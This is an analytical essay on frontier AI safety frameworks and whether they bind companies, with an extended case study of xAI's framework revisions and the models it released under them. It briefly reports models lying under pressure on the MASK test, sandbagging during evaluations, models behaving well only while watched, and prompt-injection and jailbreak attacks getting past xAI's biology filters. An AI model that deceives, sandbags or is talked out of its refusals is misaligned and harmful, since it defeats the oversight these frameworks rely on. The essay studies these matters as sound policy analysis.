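# Safety frameworks written for future AI models, and whether they constrain what companies do

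## What a frontier safety framework is and why it is written before the model exists

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. "Catastrophe" has a fairly narrow meaning here. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic used it for events that directly cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build.

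Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going on". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this structure in its definition of a framework. Companies make these promises about models they have not yet built. That is the whole point, according to supporters, but critics consider it the main weakness, because a company can hardly specify what would make a future model too dangerous, or what it would do about it, without knowing what the model will be able to do. They disagree about whether such a document changes what a company does once the model exists.

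### The if-then structure

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In the notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent.

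The "then" has two parts. The company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also keep the model weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so even a perfect filter on the company's own website would offer little protection after a theft. Until the company can do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once tests show that the ability is close.

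Nobody can directly test whether a model could help novices build and release a biological weapon, because the experiment would require them to do it. Companies mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails these could not give that help. A cautious company also leaves a margin by acting when the tests suggest that the model is close to having the dangerous ability.

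Even this simple rule needs more detail before a company can apply it. A *scope clause* defines which models the framework covers. The *capability threshold*, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on harmful requests, restricted access or protection of the weights against theft. An *amendment clause* specifies who may change the rules and how. Some companies add a *competitor clause*, which lets them lower their safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without equivalent ones; Karnofsky himself suggests such an "escape clause" for early, voluntary commitments. A *release check* lists the conditions and approvals a particular model needs before the company makes it available. *Outside enforcement* is any power a regulator, court or auditor has to make the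 company follow its framework.

Not every framework has all of these parts. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and how the company will update the document. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

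### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, building on a proposal by ARC Evals, now called METR. It based the structure on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of required safeguards, which get stricter as models become more dangerous. Claude was at ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left defining ASL-4 and above for later. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and by September 2024 Karnofsky could cite Google DeepMind's as a third.

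Governments then turned a practice of three companies into something closer to an expectation. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

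*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, follows the if-then pattern closely. The signatories promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to describe what they intend to do when a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But in the same document the signatories reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons.

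Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count, twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of every such document and still found twelve developers in September 2026. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* dated more than half of the frameworks to 2025. The French deadline fell in the same year, so the Seoul promise may well have prompted some companies to publish.

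Publishing a framework is about the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and to check, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, that had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Zhipu and France's Mistral. It also lists two partial cases: IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework concerns AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) to publish a full framework.

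### The case for writing early

The practical argument for writing a framework early is that safeguards take a long time to build. When Karnofsky wrote, anyone with patience could "jailbreak" a leading model (talk it out of its refusals), and nobody knew when researchers would solve the problem. Security strong enough to stop a serious thief also takes years, so a company that waits until its model crosses the threshold will start too late. With a written commitment, its managers can work backwards from when they expect the dangerous ability and see that the security and misuse teams need people and money now.

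Anthropic's chief executive described this effect a few weeks after the first policy came out. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he advised other companies to turn the policy's deadlines into product requirements, so that missing one would directly affect their ability to train models and ship products. He said several Anthropic teams had already had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

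Other dangerous industries wrote many of their rules after accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies may not be able to wait for accidents before writing theirs, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and abilities can appear quickly and without warning. Amodei compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new ability.

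Another argument for writing the framework early is that a promise is easier to make before money depends on breaking it. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude" or interrupt its products, so adopting it cost no revenue at the time. If a profitable model had already crossed the ASL-3 threshold without the required safeguards, the same promise would have meant withdrawing it. Early rules can also win support from people who disagree about the danger. Karnofsky argues that people who expect dangerous models soon get safeguards soon, while people who think such models will never arrive have agreed to little more than a programme of tests.

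An early date helps in one further way, because people get used to things. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 under which developers would pause if a model appeared deceptive or feigned agreement with their aims. Models have since done this or come close, according to the post. No company had written that rule, so none had to stop or explain why it went on. (A sceptic could reply that the imagined author might simply have put the line in the wrong place.)

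A company gives up little by signing early, but that doesn't make the promise easier to keep. The company has to act on it only when a valuable model crosses the line set in the commitment, and by then it has more to lose than when it signed. Having promised, it risks embarrassment or lost trust if it backs out, but only if people notice. Karnofsky concedes much of this. He writes that voluntary commitments alone should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation to take over in time. He encouraged companies to adopt these commitments and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, now works at Anthropic on the design of its policy.

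In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described what it had hoped the policy would do. It hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as conditions of launching and training models. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete on safety. Finally, it hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, this would create agreement about the danger, with evidence that Anthropic could put before other companies and governments. Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and that the third had mostly failed, because its tests often left unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.

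Only the hope about staff bears directly on whether a framework constrains the company that wrote it. Rivals can copy the form of a policy even if it binds nobody. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar documents, which is good evidence of influence but doesn't show what any of the three companies would have done without a framework.

### The objection

The critics' case runs as follows.

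1. The people who write the rule do not know the model it will apply to, so they can describe the threshold only vaguely.
2. They do not know what will make such a model safe either, so they leave the safeguard undefined.
3. When they publish the rule, no model has reached the threshold, so no present decision falls under it.
4. Before any decision does fall under it, the company can rewrite the rule.

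Therefore the rule does not constrain the company.

Published documents support each premise. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the published complaints about thresholds. One is that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in OpenAI's first framework. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on stating how much risk they will accept in terms an outsider could verify.

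Anthropic said in 2023 that it had not defined ASL-4 because that level was "too far from present systems". Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to develop safeguards but seldom specify them in advance.

Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures as standards it already followed. They therefore had no immediate effect on what it did, and its compliance with them in 2023 does not show whether a framework can constrain a company.

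*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the companies write the commitments, choose the tests, interpret the results and revise the text on their own authority. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including the rewrite of February 2026. Frequent revision could mean that a company is learning, but when Zhu traced individual commitments from version to version across the industry, 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed one. The figure is tentative because a language model did the first round of coding and no human checked the results independently of Zhu.

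Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A vague threshold can still settle clear cases, because people may agree at once that a model far beyond it has crossed it, even if they would argue for months about one near it. A company can define a missing safeguard later, while there is still time to build it. It has no decision to make now, but it will when a model reaches the threshold. The argument therefore depends mostly on how easily the company can rewrite its rule. If it can do so whenever the rule is inconvenient, precise thresholds and detailed safeguards would not help much. If rewriting is difficult, because a board must approve it, staff object or a regulator demands reasons, the rule may hold in cases where breaking it would gain the company only a little. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve changes after consulting an outside body,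 its Long Term Benefit Trust. How much such a requirement constrains a company depends on what happens when someone wants to change the policy.

Reading the frameworks more closely will not show what companies actually do. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent. These grades measure only what companies put in writing, and the researchers warn that a company may do more or less in private than it promises in public.

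### A test of constraint

We need a test that applies to decisions. A framework constrained a decision if it required something specific that the company did and probably would not have done otherwise.

A safety framework's requirements have to be specific enough that a company could fail to meet them. A promise like "We will apply appropriate safeguards" rules out almost nothing. A precise threshold is no better if crossing it doesn't require the company to do anything. The Future of Life Institute complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

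Companies also may not follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as machine-made, and worst on securing model weights.

It is hard to know what a company would have done without its framework. Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the company installs a filter against questions about biological weapons, as its framework requires. The company may have installed the filter anyway because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity, or because its customers and employees would have insisted on one. The managers who approved the framework also often decide what to do about the model, and managers cautious enough to promise a filter would probably have built one without the promise. In that case, their caution led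 to both the promise and the filter, and the framework had no effect.

It is just as easy to overlook a real constraint. If a framework works as Amodei described, staff see the threshold coming, hire early and have the safeguard ready in time, so the company doesn't delay a launch. To outsiders, this looks much the same as if the framework had changed nothing. The evidence that would distinguish the two cases, such as budgets, internal arguments and abandoned launch plans, usually stays inside the company.

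Much of the evidence therefore comes from what companies say about themselves. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". It gave the example of classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, which it built to meet ASL-3. Anthropic knows what happened, but it also has an interest in saying that its policy worked. Such claims deserve more weight when other evidence supports them, such as a delay or an expense that the company accepted, a plan that changed when a model reached the threshold, or a rival with a similar model and no such rule that behaved differently.

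## Which models a framework covers: xAI's policy from 2025 to 2026

A framework can only affect decisions about the models it covers, and companies differ in which models they cover. Anthropic's first policy covered the Claude models it was already selling. Samsung's covers AI that runs on its own devices. A November 2025 framework on METR's website (METR, 2025) covers models that the developer will "develop, make available on the market, or use", so it includes models that the developer never releases.

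xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, drew the line so that its framework covered no existing model when it came out. Later versions cover every Grok model, and xAI has published test results for many of them, so it is possible to check what the wider scope achieved.

### The draft of February 2025

xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened. It expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development". The draft then defines "Grok", for simplicity, as all such future systems. When it promises that Grok will refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, the promise is about a model that xAI had not started to build, and not about the Grok that people could use at the time.

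Dates that xAI published later show how long this exemption would have lasted. In a disclosure attached to its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it began training Grok 4 in about September 2024. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4, which came out five months after the draft. The first model in the disclosure that the draft would have covered is Grok 4.1, which xAI began training in about May 2025. But xAI had promised to update the policy within three months, by May. On that schedule, it would have replaced the draft at about the time it began training Grok 4.1.

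The usual reason to exempt work in progress, that late changes are expensive, applies only weakly to xAI's draft. A developer can add most of the draft's safeguards late, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. xAI added filters and new instructions to Grok 4 after releasing it. The reason applies better to new building codes, which usually cover only new buildings because changing a half-built house costs more than designing it properly.

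### Thresholds with the numbers left open

The draft also left its thresholds open. It lists six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill and gives each threshold as "X%", followed by an example. xAI intended to choose the tests and set the real numbers in a future version. The table below lists the example thresholds, the scores the draft cites for comparison, and Grok 4's later scores without safeguards.

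| Test | What it asks | Example threshold | Comparison in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical problems in a virology laboratory | 15% | Best models 35.4%, expert virologists 22.1% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | How to repair a faulty laboratory protocol | 50% | Human experts 79% | 76% |
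| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | Average expert 38.4% | 47% |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model 35% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% | 79% |

In the four rows where the draft cites a model's score, that score is already above the example threshold. Two of the four scores belong to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The other two rows cite only human experts, who score far above the example. Grok 4 went on to exceed all six, according to the cards that xAI published for it and for Grok 4.1. (The comparison is rough, because xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions from the VCT, and the 35 percent on Cybench allowed ten attempts at each challenge.)

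The meaning of these numerical thresholds depends on whether xAI was measuring a model's ability or its behaviour. If they applied to ability, meaning what a model can do with its safeguards off, leading models had crossed several of them before xAI wrote them down, and any new Grok presumably would have too. Such a threshold can still be useful, because it means that every model needs the safeguards. But the company then has to specify those safeguards, and the draft lists only examples that xAI might "potentially utilize".

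The other reading is that the thresholds applied to the finished product. A model that refuses to answer questions about virology will score badly on a virology test, so a limit of 15 percent would make sense as a check on refusals. One sentence in the draft supports this reading by calling safeguards "adequate only if" Grok's results stay within the thresholds. But a low score on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence that a determined user couldn't get round the refusals. Many of the questions also resemble ones that honest researchers ask, so a model that passed by refusing them would be less useful to those researchers. For its later model cards, xAI ran these tests with safeguards removed to measure ability, and set no limit on the scores.

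Even for models it covers, the draft does not make the thresholds binding. After the sentence about adequate safeguards, xAI adds that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. Its example is a model that could help attackers break into computers but would help defenders more. That is a reasonable argument about hacking, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. But the clause isn't limited to hacking, and xAI does not explain how it would weigh the benefits or who would decide. xAI could therefore follow the policy and still release a model that is in scope and over the threshold.

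### Grok 4 and the policy of August 2025

xAI did not publish the promised update by the end of May. On 9 July 2025 it launched Grok 4 in a demonstration during which Musk called the model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). A day earlier, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Most leading companies release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A week after the launch, Nolan reported in Fortune that Grok 4 had none (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

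Both documents came out on 20 August, six weeks after the release. xAI's new *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is no longer limited to future models and covers "AI models such as Grok". It also replaces the six open thresholds with two numbers, which xAI calls risk acceptance criteria for deployment.

- A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". These come from a set of questions about biology and chemistry that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
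- A model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

The second number is the one the draft gave as an example for MASK, now without the "e.g." Neither criterion is a capability threshold, because both apply to every model regardless of its capabilities. One advantage is that xAI could test whether its current model refused, without having to predict which score would make a future model dangerous.

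Several other promises weakened as the scope widened. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe and would shut down a system that made one materially more likely. By August, it "may" do either. xAI also replaced the sentence that made safeguards adequate only within the thresholds with one stating that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on test results. The clause about benefits remains, but its example now covers only releases to trusted parties.

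xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43 percent on MASK, which is inside the limit. It does not report the other criterion. The card contains a similar figure, since Grok 4 answered between 0 and 1 percent of a broad set of harmful requests, including when testers tried to jailbreak it. But that set covers crimes from fraud to terrorism, and it is not the SecureBio set named in the policy. It was also narrower than the card suggests. The card describes thousands of requests in six languages, and three months later xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier cards had reported results for the English ones only.

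The safeguards mattered because xAI itself judged Grok 4's biological abilities to be well above those of human experts. According to the card, the safeguards were filters, refusal training and a system prompt, meaning standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, wrote that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. He found that it still complied with a plain request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin after xAI had published the card, but stopped some days later. The written policy and working safeguards for Grok 4 therefore arrived within weeks of each other, after xAI had released the model. The policy may have prompted the safeguards, or both may have been a response to the criticism in July.

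### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Most of Stein-Perlman's post is about the MASK criterion, the policy's only numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers then ask the model the same thing in a neutral setting and count a lie if the two answers conflict. This measures whether a model will give false answers to suit its assigned role. People who worry about loss of control mostly worry instead about a model with its own aims that behaves well while it is being watched, and such a model could easily pass MASK.

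He also thinks that 50 percent would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can pass without often being honest. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in only 14 percent.

Stein-Perlman is less critical of the 1-in-20 criterion, which he considers "on the right track", but he objects that the policy does not specify whether the limit applies when users try to jailbreak the model. A low average can also mislead. If one trick reliably gets past the model's refusals, users will share it, so it hardly matters that a hundred others fail. He would prefer that xAI have people attack the safeguards and publish what they find.

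According to Stein-Perlman's post, the first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI removed this passage within two days without changing the card's date. It kept the reassuring result that third-party tests put Grok 4 below a human professional at hacking, but did not name the tester.

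xAI had not replied when the post appeared on AI Lab Watch, a week after its first publication. The model cards that followed contain no reply to him either, but they do report scores that readers can compare with the limits.

### Later models against the two limits

The MASK limit met a difficult case within a week. The table gives the dishonesty rates from the model cards that xAI published while the limit was in force. (It had released Grok 4 itself six weeks before it set the limit.)

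| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty on MASK (limit 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified version of the test) |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, even though its rate exceeded the limit by more than 20 points. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the rate is higher than Grok 4's but does not mention the limit. xAI writes that the result "does not pose serious concerns", in effect because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet the same card explains that xAI ran the general safety tests because people could use the model that way.

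The policy contains no exception for programming models. In a note added to the LessWrong copy of his post, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the limit applies to deployment "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". xAI could reasonably have argued that MASK was a poor test for a coding tool, but it made the exception after the model had failed rather than writing it into the scope clause beforehand. The clause about benefits might also have covered the release, though the card does not cite it.

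Grok 4 Fast passed only when it reasoned before answering. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) calls the increase "noticeable" and again leaves out the limit. Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without it, so the model still failed when it did not reason. The August policy states that xAI instructs its models not to deceive users, but the card contradicts itself on whether xAI did so for Grok 4 Fast. One passage reports that xAI put such an instruction in place, and another that the deployed system prompt had none. xAI advised developers who cared about truthfulness to add the instruction themselves and keep reasoning on.

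The Grok 4.1 card has the closest published evidence on whether xAI meets its limit on restricted queries. xAI tested the filter that screens requests about restricted biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3 percent of direct requests about biology, which would meet a limit of 1 in 20. When testers disguised the requests with prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions), it missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. These results are for the filter alone, and the model may have refused some of the requests that got through. But the filter may be well outside the limit if jailbreaks count toward it, which is the question Stein-Perlman raised.

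By April 2026, xAI was publishing less that readers could check. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests but gives no figure. The reported MASK result is much better than before, but xAI had modified the test and did not run it on the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20.

The MASK limit did badly as a constraint on xAI's decisions. One model clearly failed it, and the failure did not stop or visibly delay the release. The limit still had some value because it was precise enough for anyone who read two short documents to see that xAI had missed its own target.

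### From two numbers to none

xAI revised the policy on 30 December 2025, renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and declared that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. Most of the text is the same. Both numbers remain, and so does the clause about benefits. The main change in scope concerns the use of models inside the company. The February draft had mentioned safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment", and the August version had dropped the word "internal". The December version promises a review of catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before "extensive rollout" within xAI. It does not define "extensive" or set a result that the model must achieve.

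In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) now follows the terms of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and assesses four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable", and it makes this assessment a precondition for public release. The new version drops the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad result.

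On paper, this is the strictest rule xAI has written. It covers a model from development onwards, and if the risk is unacceptable, xAI must either stop or reduce it before continuing. But the framework drops both limits from 2025 and contains no numerical thresholds. It refers to "risk tiers", safety margins and whether a model has reached "a threshold" without giving a value for any of them, and the final decision is "an overall judgment" based on all the evidence.

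The 2026 rule forbids only what xAI itself finds unacceptable, so nobody outside the company can tell from the framework which result would have led it to hold a model back. A supporter could argue that MASK was a bad measure, and that a company that weighs all its evidence honestly will make better decisions than one that checks a single score. Between February 2025 and June 2026, xAI's framework went from covering no existing model to covering all of them at every stage, but it became harder to say what a covered model has to achieve.

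The first major release under the new version came eight days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July. The model card is dated 14 July, a delay of six days, compared with six weeks for Grok 4. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California's law by releasing the model without a transparency report.

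In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI says it now tracks the honesty test as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It has also changed the grading so that obvious role-play, such as marketing a zoo when told to, no longer counts as lying, which seems fair. Under the new grading, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67 percent of cases. That figure can't be compared with the 43 percent for Grok 4, because it is impossible to tell how much of the fall comes from a more honest model and how much from a more lenient test.

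The refusal results look better too. Grok 4.5 refused about 98 percent of dangerous biology requests and 97 percent of chemistry ones, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 100 percent for both in August. These results come from the company's own question sets, which may differ from the SecureBio set. If they are similar, both models would have met the old limit of 1 in 20, and xAI would not have needed to drop that limit to release them. xAI does not explain in the June framework why it dropped the limit.

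xAI's model cards still refer to thresholds. They describe Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" and Grok 4.6's scores as below "the FAIF safety thresholds", meaning those of the company's framework. The June text states no such thresholds, and the August and December 2025 versions had none for this kind of knowledge. xAI gave figures for these tests only as examples, in its first draft. The example for the virology test was 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on that test, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4. If xAI has a threshold for it, that threshold must be above 67.4 percent, more than three times the experts' average.

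## Why capability thresholds set in advance are hard to apply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unlike xAI, publish thresholds written mostly in words and not as test scores. A threshold described as helping someone build a biological weapon does not specify what to measure. To decide whether a particular model has crossed it, a company has to imagine an attack, decide how much help is too much, choose tests that can substitute for a real attack, score the model, and interpret the scores. Reasonable people could make each of these choices differently.

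### From a threat to a finding

A company starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, with what resources, and how a model would help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it closely, including that there is a plausible path to severe harm and that the tools of 2021 were not enough to cause it. OpenAI decides which dangers qualify. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies with frameworks track two to four kinds of danger, and that most don't explain why they chose those. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios.

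The choice of scenario affects every later step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons and another for new ones. For the second, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, working on something at least as harmful as COVID-19. A test of whether a student can follow a laboratory protocol would reveal little about how much a model could help that team.

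Companies can't directly test whether a model would enable serious harm, so they test related skills, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. A model does better when it can use tools, reason step by step or make several attempts, and a determined attacker would use all of these. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques like these, though it thought it probably hadn't seriously underrated its models. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't prevent this, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored, which requires judgment.

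Testers usually want a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science did not allow confident predictions about how large the margin should be. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its warning lines alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and draws up a response. The response will usually include safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from danger, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it means that Google does not have to adopt any particular safeguard after a high score, only to assess the model and plan a response.

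Finally, someone has to weigh the scores together with expert opinion and whatever else the company knows. Google acknowledges that this will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two careful teams could test the same model against the same threshold and disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

### One danger, three wordings

The table compares the thresholds for helping relatively unskilled or poorly funded people with biological weapons. All three companies have other thresholds as well.

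| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| To do what | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Develop, prepare or carry out an attack |
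| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe harm: thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still classifying a new model under the framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

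The same model could cross one of the three thresholds and not another, even though they look alike. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with using the weapon. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, meaning the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A very small increase in the chance of a very deadly attack could therefore be enough to cross it, but Google doesn't say how much expected harm is too much.

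The baseline matters even more as AI spreads. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what rival models already offer. A company that leaves the baseline open can argue that its model adds little to what is available today, which gets easier to argue with every model its rivals release. Anthropic sets a baseline in its threshold for new weapons (a world with only the best AI models of 2023) but not in its threshold for known ones.

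None of the companies puts a number on "significantly", "meaningful" or "uplift", and Google has become less specific over time. Its February 2025 version mentioned self-replicating agents and scientific protocols with both peaceful and hostile uses. In September 2025 it replaced these with uplift in "reference scenarios", which the current framework does not describe. Google DeepMind (2025) said the revision "sharpened" the definitions, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave it a lower score for precision. Both assessments may be fair, because Google narrowed the thresholds to the worst threats but removed details that outsiders could have checked.

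In April 2026 Google added a lower level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. This gives Google a reason to act earlier, but it also adds another boundary to judge.

### The zone of ambiguity

As long as models failed the quick biology tests, Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk was low. In February 2026 it wrote that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can no longer make that argument, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

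A model that fails a written test of the relevant knowledge probably lacks the capability a threshold describes, but a model that passes may still be unable to carry out the task in practice. Once every model passes, the test no longer helps show which ones have crossed the threshold, and evaluators have to watch models attempt realistic versions of the task.

In biology, a practical test means watching people work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous content were off. The assessors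 did not know which group each sample came from.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols or help from staff. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes.

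Only four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent to 55 percent), but chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

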